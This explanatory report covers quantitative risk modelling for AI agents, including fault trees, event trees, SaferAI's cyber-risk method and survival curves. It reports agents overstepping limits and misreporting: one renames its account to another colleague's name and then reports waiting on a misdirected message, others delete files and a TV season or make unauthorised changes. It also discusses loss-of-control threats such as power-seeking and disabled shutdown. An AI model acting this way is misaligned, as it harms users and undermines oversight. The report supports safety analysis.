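# Risk Modelling for Autonomous AI Systems: Estimating Hazards from Agents That Act in Sequence

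## Hazards that build up over a sequence of actions

Risk modelling for autonomous AI systems means estimating how often such systems will cause harm, and how much. Engineers have long made the same kind of estimate for reactors and aircraft. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, split the work into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a source of danger to the damage, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to each scenario. The systems considered here are agents, which are AI systems that choose actions one after another and observe the results in between. An agent usually consists of a large language model (a program trained to produce text) and software that connects the model to tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. It may act dozens or thousands of times before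 anyone checks the outcome, so small chances of error accumulate and early mistakes affect later steps.

### An ordinary case

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent working in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

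Administrators rename accounts every day, people sometimes write to the wrong colleague, and waiting does no damage. The hazard comes from how these steps connect. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside its own working memory. A reviewer who sampled actions at random would probably have missed both.

The whole episode is one run, meaning one execution of an agent on one task from start to end. The record of a run is its trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and observations x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂ and so on. A state x is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including things the agent cannot see. Here the state includes the name on the account and the agent's mistaken record that it has written to Alex. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action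 from what it has observed so far. That rule usually has some randomness in it, so two runs on the same task can differ, and we can assign a probability to a run going wrong.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean as an example. It is the same hazard to everyone, but the risk is great when crossing it in a rowboat and small when crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth. In the chat case, the hazard is an administrator's power over other people's accounts, held by a program that may misuse it. Harm is the damage that actually occurs, such as a confidential message reaching the wrong person.

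Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, dᵢ)}, each containing a scenario s, its probability p and a measure of the damage d. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence". Under that formula, a one-in-ten chance of losing €10 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing €1 million both come to €1, but no company would treat them alike. They also add a final triplet to cover all the scenarios nobody has thought of, which forces the analyst to put a number on what the list leaves out.

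A hazard rate is the chance that a failure happens at the next step or moment, given that none has happened yet. It differs from a hazard, such as the administrator's power over accounts. If one in 500 runs that have gone well for ten steps goes wrong at the eleventh, the hazard rate at step eleven is 0.002.

### Two basic sums

Suppose a task has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. The chance that it gets all of them right is p multiplied by itself N times:

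P(all N steps succeed) = p^N

With p = 0.99, this gives a 90% chance of success over ten steps and 37% over a hundred. The chance first drops below one half at 69 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that an agent succeeds with probability s on a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the halfway point from 69 steps to 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single answers, therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer.

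The other sum concerns failures that are very unlikely in any one run. If a run fails with probability p, it avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and N runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

P(at least one failure in N runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each run independently has a probability p of one in a million of failing, the chance of at least one failure in N = one million runs is about 63%. The chance is below 100% because some batches of a million runs will contain two or three failures and others none. At 100,000 runs it is 9.5%, close to the product Np, and at three million it is 95%. A developer who tests an agent ten thousand times has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that will probably occur within the first million runs of a busy service.

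Both calculations assume independence, meaning that the outcome of one step, or one run, carries no information about the next. They also assume that the probability stays constant, and p^N assumes that the agent never repairs an error. None of these assumptions is safe for agents. If every step still has a 99% chance of success but the steps are not independent, the chance of 69 faultless steps can be anywhere between 31% and 99%. It is 99% if the errors all fall in the same 1% of runs, and 31% if no run contains more than one error.

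Dependence matters just as much between runs. If a software update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a fault, and the fault would make one run in a thousand fail, then each run's overall chance of failure is one in a million. The chance of seeing any failure in a million runs is about 0.1%, compared with 63% if the runs failed independently, but if failures do occur, there will be about a thousand of them. Dependence makes the failures cluster without changing their expected number, which is one in both cases.

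### What a sequence adds

Unlike a chatbot's single wrong answer, an agent's wrong answer becomes an input to its later steps, so the final output can be consistent but wrong. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders, where one slip can shift every later decision onto the wrong record. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong identifier stays in the agent's working files, where later steps reuse it as if it were correct.

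Sinha and colleagues tested one version of this. They gave language models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers, supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in that test fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong earlier answers into the history at a chosen rate. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were affected just as much. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, so the tendency of a model to continue the pattern of its own mistakes may matter less for current agents. However, reasoning does not help much with a wrong figure in a ledger if nothing prompts the agent to look at the ledger again.

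Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the study did not check its annotations against human ones, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents notice a mistake, fix it and go on to succeed.

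Such repairs make p^N too pessimistic. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of success doesn't fall to 50% until 693 steps. But recovery tends to get harder after something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Later sections use survival curves to model how the chance of failure changes, and Markov chains to model movement between sound and faulty states.

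Some errors cannot be undone. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that Anthropic's Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine page-renumbering job. Baude recovered the files only because the storage service Dropbox kept old versions outside the agent's reach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a television production's server wiped a finished season, which apparently now cannot air. The two agents made much the same kind of mistake, but the outcomes differed because of a safeguard that was not part of either agent. A risk estimate therefore has to cover the agent's surroundings as well as the model.

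An agent's actions also change the situations it meets later. In the chat case, once the account is named Alex Turner, anyone who searches for Alex, including the agent, may find the wrong person. Failed attempts also lead the agent into obstacles that it would not meet if the task went smoothly. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to use aggressive or out-of-bounds methods when they met unexpected difficulties. A test that scores isolated answers to clear-cut questions will contain few such difficulties.

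Finally, a hazard may arise only from a combination of facts or actions that seem harmless separately. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and medication interactions, that an agent can notice only by combining two harmless facts from different screens. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests them on harmful objectives reached through a series of locally plausible actions. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that the law should limit how long an agent may act alone. The paper's premise is that single actions are harmless, because developers can spot and exclude the harmful ones, but that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands is safe. This overstates the safety of single actions, since whether deleting a folder is harmless depends on the folder. Still, the argument shows why a list of forbidden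 actions cannot replace a model of the sequence.

### Failing the task and causing harm

So far, "failure" has covered two things. An agent can fail at its task without causing harm, as when it finds two emails that fit a request, asks which one the user meant and gets no reply. It can also complete the task but cause damage along the way. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent could upload a code repository as asked but publish a secret access key with it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found irreversible, destructive actions in some runs that had been scored as solved.

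*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) puts numbers on the overlap. Its researchers ran eleven models, mostly since replaced by newer ones, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. A program checked whether each run reached the user's goal and, separately, whether it changed anything the user had not authorised. Their published rates imply this split of all 2,211 runs:

| | No unauthorised change | Unauthorised change |
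|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 77.8% | 11.4% |
| Goal missed | 7.0% | 3.8% |

In 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, the agent also did something it should not have. But this figure includes 45 tasks where the request was deliberately ambiguous and the agent should have asked for clarification. Those tasks had no goal to miss, so every run counted as reaching it. On the other 156 tasks, the share is lower but still 4.1%. Success rates do little to predict unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs respectively, but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5%. An unauthorised change is also not necessarily harmful, and these figures count a stray comment on an internal ticket the same as an email to the wrong customer.

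Safety engineers knew long before AI agents that an accident can happen without any component failing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. The software engineers had been told that such signals would indicate touchdown, so the software shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface. It crashed even though the legs and the software had both worked as specified.

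A reliability score therefore does not measure risk. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score agents on consistency, robustness and predictability, and average the three. They compute safety separately, from the probability that a run violates a constraint and the average severity when it does. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise appear excellent. Touzet and colleagues similarly point out that capability test scores are inputs to a risk model and do not by themselves measure expected harm.

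### What can be estimated

Five quantities recur in work on agent risk, and they are easy to confuse because each can be called "the failure rate". The table illustrates them with one invented case, in which an agent manages a company's files and a failure is a deletion that nobody can reverse. Each run has 50 steps at which this could happen, and such a deletion costs €40,000 on average.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
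|---|---|---|
| Per-step rate | Hazard rate at one step | 2 in 10 million |
| Per-run probability | Chance of at least one such failure in a run | 1 in 100,000 |
| Probability over a campaign | Chance of at least one in a series of attempts at the same goal, here 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Expected loss | Probability times average damage | €0.40 per run |
| Frequency in deployment | Failures per unit of time in actual use, here at 3,000 runs a day | About 11 a year |

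The second and third rows are calculated from 1 − (1 − p)^N, which assumes independence. The last row doesn't need that assumption, because the average number of failures is the same whether or not they cluster, but it does need the per-run probability to hold for the company's real mix of files and requests. The units also matter, because forty cents per run comes to about €440,000 a year at this volume.

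Before the agent goes into service, the figure of eleven deletions a year is a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. After a year, the company can count the actual deletions to get what they call a frequency.

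## Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks from hazard to harm

Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks combine data on more common events to estimate the probability of a harm that is too rare to measure directly. For example, a company whose agent has never destroyed an important file may still know how often the agent touches the wrong folder, how often staff notice, and how often a backup works. It can use these figures to estimate how likely such a loss is.

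### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The analyst writes the harm at the top, asks what would have to happen to bring it about, asks the same about each cause, and stops at events whose probability someone can estimate. Gates join the events. Under an AND gate all the events must happen, and under an OR gate any one is enough. For independent events:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

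OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose the harm is the permanent loss of a client's folder, which happens only if the agent deletes the wrong folder and the backup fails. The agent may delete the wrong folder because it misreads the request (6 runs in 10,000), because two folders have similar names (3 in 10,000) or because an outsider planted an instruction in a document it opens (1 in 10,000). The OR gate combines these into a probability of wrong deletion of almost exactly 1 in 1,000 runs. If 2% of backups fail when needed, the AND gate gives a probability of permanent loss of 1 in 50,000 runs.

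This result depends on the backup failing independently of the deletion. If the agent can also write to the backup drive, one misreading may wipe both copies. If that happens in half the cases, the company loses a folder about once in 2,000 runs, 25 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

### An event tree for an out-of-scope action

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event to its possible outcomes. Suppose the initiating event is an out-of-scope action, such as editing files in a folder that nobody asked the agent to touch. If this happens once in 10,000 runs and a company makes 100,000 runs a year, it should expect about ten such actions a year. The tree then branches on whether anyone notices within a day, whether staff can undo the action, and how bad the loss is if they can't. Each probability is conditional on the branches before it. For example, staff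 are less likely to be able to undo an action that nobody noticed within a day.

| Noticed within a day? | Undone? | Lasting loss | Share of out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (80%) | Yes (90%) | None | 72% |
| Yes (80%) | No (10%) | Minor (90%) | 7.2% |
| Yes (80%) | No (10%) | Severe (10%) | 0.8% |
| No (20%) | Yes (30%) | None | 6% |
| No (20%) | No (70%) | Minor (70%) | 9.8% |
| No (20%) | No (70%) | Severe (30%) | 4.2% |

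Severe losses make up 5% of the total, so the company should expect one about every two years. Most of them come from actions that nobody noticed in time. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% would cut severe losses by 40%, whereas halving the number of noticed actions that aren't undone would cut them by 8%.

In practice, the company would not know any of these inputs exactly. Suppose it is 90% confident that the rate of out-of-scope actions lies between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000 runs. It estimates that someone would notice 65–95% of these actions, and that 80–100% of noticed actions and 10–50% of the rest would be reversed. Among irreversible actions, it estimates that 5–15% of those noticed and 10–50% of those unnoticed would cause severe losses. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each range, uses the tree to calculate the number of severe losses, records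 the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

If the rate of out-of-scope actions follows a lognormal curve (so that an estimate five times too high is as likely as one five times too low) and every value within the other ranges is equally likely, the median is about 0.4 severe losses a year. Ninety per cent of the draws lie between roughly 0.07 and 2.7, a fortyfold spread that is lost when the result is given only as one loss every two years. The mean is higher than the median, at about 0.8, because a minority of draws have high rates. If the company knew that the rate of out-of-scope actions was exactly 1 in 10,000, the range would shrink to about 0.2 to 1. It should therefore count those actions before it spends money on refining anything else.

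The spread reflects the company's uncertainty about its own rates, and chance adds further uncertainty. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, illustrates the difference with dice. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but if the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are also uncertain. More data can show whether the die is loaded but can't make the next throw predictable.

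### Bayesian networks

An event tree becomes unwieldy when one background condition affects several branches. A Bayesian network handles this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes.

Suppose 10% of requests to the agent are ambiguous. The agent goes out of scope on 1% of ambiguous requests and 0.1% of clear ones. Reviewers miss half of the out-of-scope actions that follow an ambiguous request, since the action might be what the user meant, but only 10% of the others. Then:

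P(out of scope and missed) = (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1) = 0.00059

An analyst who ignored the shared cause would multiply the agent's average error rate (0.19%) by the reviewers' average miss rate across all requests (14%) and get 0.00027. This is less than half the true figure, because ambiguity makes the agent and the reviewers more likely to make mistakes on the same requests.

Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects to causes, by Bayes' rule. Once the company learns that the agent went out of scope, the probability that the request was ambiguous rises from 10% to 0.001/0.0019, or 53%, so the chance that a reviewer will miss the action also rises, from 14% to 31%.

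### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers call this family of methods probabilistic risk assessment, and its first major test was in nuclear power. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a meeting in March 1972 between Stephen Hanauer of the US Atomic Energy Commission and Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Commission had recruited Rasmussen to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components, and no such accident had ever happened. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates US reactors, some officials hoped that fault trees would prove reactors safe. Rasmussen and his colleague Saul Levine took fault-tree methods well beyond earlier work but had little data to put into them.

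The study appeared in 1975 as WASH-1400. Its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities more confidently than the calculations justified. Congressman Udall expressed misgivings in a letter (NRC, 1979), and the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected that the summary's "soothing tones" hid the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it accepted these findings in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study* (1979).

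Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The NRC's history credits the accident with rescuing the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to a meltdown. But one accident is very little evidence of whether a small probability was correct, and the argument over the numbers continued. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concludes that the results were too optimistic by a factor of less than four at most, and were more likely too pessimistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that plant risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows. The same criticism applies to the event tree above, where the detection rate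 depends on how carefully people check the agent's work.

### SaferAI's method

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a general method for building such models for AI, along with a first large application. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method in six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to criminals and states that use AI to attack computer systems. The hazard there is a human attacker with an AI tool rather than an agent misbehaving on its own, but a cyberattack is also a sequence of steps.

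To choose scenarios, the team first combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities, and then cut these down to nine. The nine range from phishing emails sent by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states.

The second step breaks each scenario into factors that someone can estimate:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

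To estimate the probability of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the steps form an AND gate, with each step's probability conditional on success at the step before. If an attacker can try several techniques within a step, those techniques form an OR gate. If the attacker must commit to one, they form what the team calls a CHOICE gate. Small gains compound, as with p^N. Raising the probability of success at each of six steps from 60% to 70% raises that of the whole attack from 4.7% to 11.8%.

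Third, the team estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, using incident records and published statistics, and asked a specialist to check the values. To test whether such checks catch errors, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. Few expert reviews include such a test, although this one was small.

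The fourth step is to select measurable indicators of AI capability, for which the team used two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. The fifth is expert elicitation, the structured collection of judgements where data is lacking. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They estimated, for example, how likely a given criminal group would be to complete a given step with an AI able to solve tasks up to a stated difficulty. Each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by experienced forecasters and revised their answers privately.

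Each person had to give 50 such sets of answers for a single scenario, so the human panel covered only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts.

The last step turns the answers into probability curves and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a curve called PERT, whose mean is:

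mean = (lower bound + 4 × most likely value + upper bound) / 6

An estimate with bounds of 10 and 120 attackers and a most likely value of 20 has a mean of 35. In each round, the simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. A pessimistic expert's high estimates are therefore used together, and the final range reflects how much the experts differ in outlook.

### What the cyber models produced

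In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had none. It rose most for phishing by hobbyists. Neither the number of attacks nor their quality explained the increase across all scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. However, Murray and colleagues noticed that they also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. In the PERT example, changing the bounds from 10 and 120 to 15 and 25 lowers the mean from 35 to 20, even though the best guess stays at 20. Some of the apparent benefit is therefore an artefact of how the model filled in its ranges.

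The scenario estimated by both human experts and Claude shows how uncertain the totals are. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies three quantities, so if each were 70% lower, the product would shrink by a factor of 37. In the actual results, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times Claude's. The human results were also very skewed, with a mean higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values. Both ranges are for average annual damage, so they leave out the variation between quiet and disastrous years.

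The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range. Some of the nine did give wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's (a correlation of 0.8), but others hardly did (0.08). One expert, who apparently overlooked the baseline, estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI.

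The models also hold defences fixed while attackers improve, and they treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success. Both assumptions are doubtful, since heavier losses should prompt companies to improve their defences and easier attacks should attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and the tenfold gap between the estimates from their two sets of experts is reason enough to follow that advice.

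### Systems without component failure rates

A reactor's fault tree can use failure rates for pumps and valves because engineers have tested many similar ones. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that this approach does not carry over to AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The system may also fail in ways its designers did not include in the tree, and a new release or further training can suddenly change its behaviour.

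Their framework starts from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the access it has to the outside world, and asks what harm each could lead to. Assessors trace the path from there to damage in society and write down their evidence and assumptions. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude, because precise probabilities would suggest knowledge that nobody has. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood has three factors:

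P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Broad ranges reflect uncertainty better than precise decimals, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If three factors each have a tenfold range, their product can vary a thousandfold. Such an estimate can distinguish a remote danger from a pressing one, but it will seldom show whether a new safeguard has halved the risk.

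System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control rather than failures of components. It models a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to systems that contain AI. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in some situation, including commands given too late or not at all. Finally, the analyst asks how each unsafe action could arise, for example from a faulty decision rule, a delayed signal, or a controller's incorrect model of the process.

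The agent that renamed itself Alex Turner fits this scheme well. The user administration page and the chat software both worked as designed, so a list of broken components would be empty. The rename was an unsafe control action because it gave one account another person's identity. The agent then waited a long time because it had a mistaken picture of the process, based on its false record of having written to Alex. The analysis can include both steps without a failure rate for either. But STPA produces no probabilities, so analysts can't use it to decide which unsafe action to address first. It is most useful as a source of branches for an event tree.

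### A bowtie model of losing control

A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at a central event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. A June 2026 model applies this structure to the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It has six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. Multiplying the values along each threat's row gives its contribution to the total.

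| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that each barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| AI that only appears to share human aims | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| Permanent lock-in of wrong values | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| Disabled shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
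| Malicious misuse | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

The contributions add up to 12.4% before rounding. The published simulation, which gives each input a range, has a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%, so the central figure follows from the inputs.

The interval is narrow only because the simulation draws all 23 inputs independently, so high values for some tend to cancel low values for others. But if published estimates are too optimistic for one safeguard, they are probably too optimistic for others. Setting every input to the bottom of its published range gives 4.3%, and setting them all to the top gives 30%. Even the model's own sensitivity test, which varies only the six starting probabilities, gives results from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the 90% interval.

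The barriers may also fail together. Limits on computing power and techniques for aligning AI with human aims each appear in three of the rows. If the barriers in each row failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the central inputs would give a total of 38%.

Many of the inputs are guesses. According to the model's notes, no source states the ranges used for several of the barriers. The 60% failure rate for confining an AI rests partly on role-playing experiments in which one person, acting as the AI, tried to talk another into releasing it. Other inputs draw on published forecasts of the overall danger, such as a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI. The result's agreement with expert forecasts, emphasized in the model's conclusions, is therefore weak confirmation.

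The model's severity score wrongly includes the probability that humans lose control. The score is supposed to measure expected severity once control has already been lost, but the formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing it. This is the main reason the score is only 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, a result presented as a sign that mitigation mostly works. Without that factor, the central inputs give about 14, which is off the scale because the model adds up six consequences that can happen together.

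### Unlisted failures and untested experts

Every method in this section requires somebody to think of the failures first. Kaplan and Garrick add an extra triplet for unknown scenarios, but nobody has a sound way to fill it in. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a generous safety margin instead. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation and three other industries all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Such guarantees are hard to give for AI models, because developers train them instead of designing them by hand. Some protections still work against failures that nobody listed. For example, a backup that the agent cannot reach lets operators restore a file no matter why it was deleted.

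The other half of the objection is that the experts lack relevant experience. Paté-Cornell advises using experts only for the parts of an analysis where they have real experience. A security specialist has seen many network breaches, but nobody has seen an advanced AI escape human control or has a record of correct forecasts about it. Averaging nine such opinions reduces the effect of individual quirks but does not remove any error that all nine share.

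Defenders of the models reply that an explicit structure shows where people disagree. Two experts who estimate annual damage at $10 million and $1 billion can find out whether they differ about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the size of the ransom. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be publicly proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and it doesn't happen, the model's makers have to explain why, whereas a prediction that risk will grow "significantly" is hard to disprove.

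This reply is good but incomplete, because people may agree on every number in the tree and still reject the total if they think the tree has the wrong structure. An expert who answers one broad question about annual damage can allow for new defences, copycat attacks and routes to harm that are missing from the tree. Murray and colleagues accept that finer detail makes each question easier but leaves out possibilities that a broader judgement might have covered. Nobody has yet shown which approach forecasts AI risks better, and asking the same experts both kinds of question would be an obvious test.

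For everyday agent failures, a company can replace much of the judgement with measurement. It can stage a hundred out-of-scope edits in a copy of its files and count how many its staff notice within a day and how many they manage to undo.

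## How the chance of failure grows with the length of a run

An event tree that gives every run a 1-in-10,000 chance of an out-of-scope action treats a five-minute job and a two-day job alike. Survival analysis makes the chance depend on the length of the run. Doctors use this branch of statistics to study how long patients live, and engineers to study how long parts last. Its central quantity is the survival function S(t), the probability that no failure has happened by time or step t.

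### From hazard rate to survival curve

Let hᵢ be the hazard rate at step i. A run that has reached step i without failing gets through it with probability 1 − hᵢ, so:

S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ)

If the hazard rate is the same at every step, this becomes (1 − h)^t, which is the same as p^N for independent steps, with p = 1 − h and N = t. The general formula holds even when the steps aren't independent, because each hᵢ is already conditional on the run having survived the earlier steps.

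If time is continuous, the chance of failure in a very short interval dt is h(t)dt, so S falls at the rate dS/dt = −h(t)S(t). The solution is:

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

Here H(t) is the hazard rate added up from the start to time t. If the rate is a constant h, then H(t) = ht and the curve is exponential, as in radioactive decay. Half the remaining runs fail in each period of length ln(2)/h, called the half-life, however long those runs have already lasted.

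The Weibull curve allows the rate to change. If T₅₀ is the time by which half the runs have failed, the curve is:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

The hazard rate is then proportional to t^(k−1), where t is the elapsed time and k is the shape parameter. It is constant if k equals 1, rises if k is above 1 (as with a part that wears out) and falls if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate falls by 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

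### Runs that end before they fail

The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates S(t) from records without assuming any such formula. The difficulty is that many runs end before they fail, because an operator stops them or they reach a limit on steps. Statisticians call these runs right-censored, since all anyone knows is that a failure would have come later than the last observation. At each step where failures occur, the method compares the number of failures d with the number of runs n still under observation just before, and multiplies the results:

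S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)…

Suppose a company watches ten runs. One fails at step 5, operators stop two at step 8, one fails at step 12, operators stop two more at step 20, one fails at step 30, and the last three reach the limit of 50 steps. Ten runs were under observation just before the first failure, seven before the second and four before the third, so the estimated chance that a run lasts 50 steps without failing is 9/10 × 6/7 × 3/4, or 58%. Counting the stopped runs as successes would give 70%, and discarding them would give 50%.

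The method is valid only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to its risk of failure. A fixed limit on steps meets this condition. If an operator stops runs that seem to be going wrong, the curve will understate the risk.

### Ord's half-life

Most of the argument about the shape of agents' survival curves concerns data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR measures length by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averaging the times of those who succeed. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster. *AI R&D-relevant model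 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. Ord's reasoning was that a long task may consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the 50% horizon:

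T(p) = T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

This makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth.

The exponential curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, judged by eye, and it has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, fairly close to the third that a constant failure rate predicts. However, METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so this partly compares one formula with another. The curve fitted the human results less well. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which under a constant rate implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was still above 20%.

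### Evidence for a falling rate

Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate was probably wrong. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

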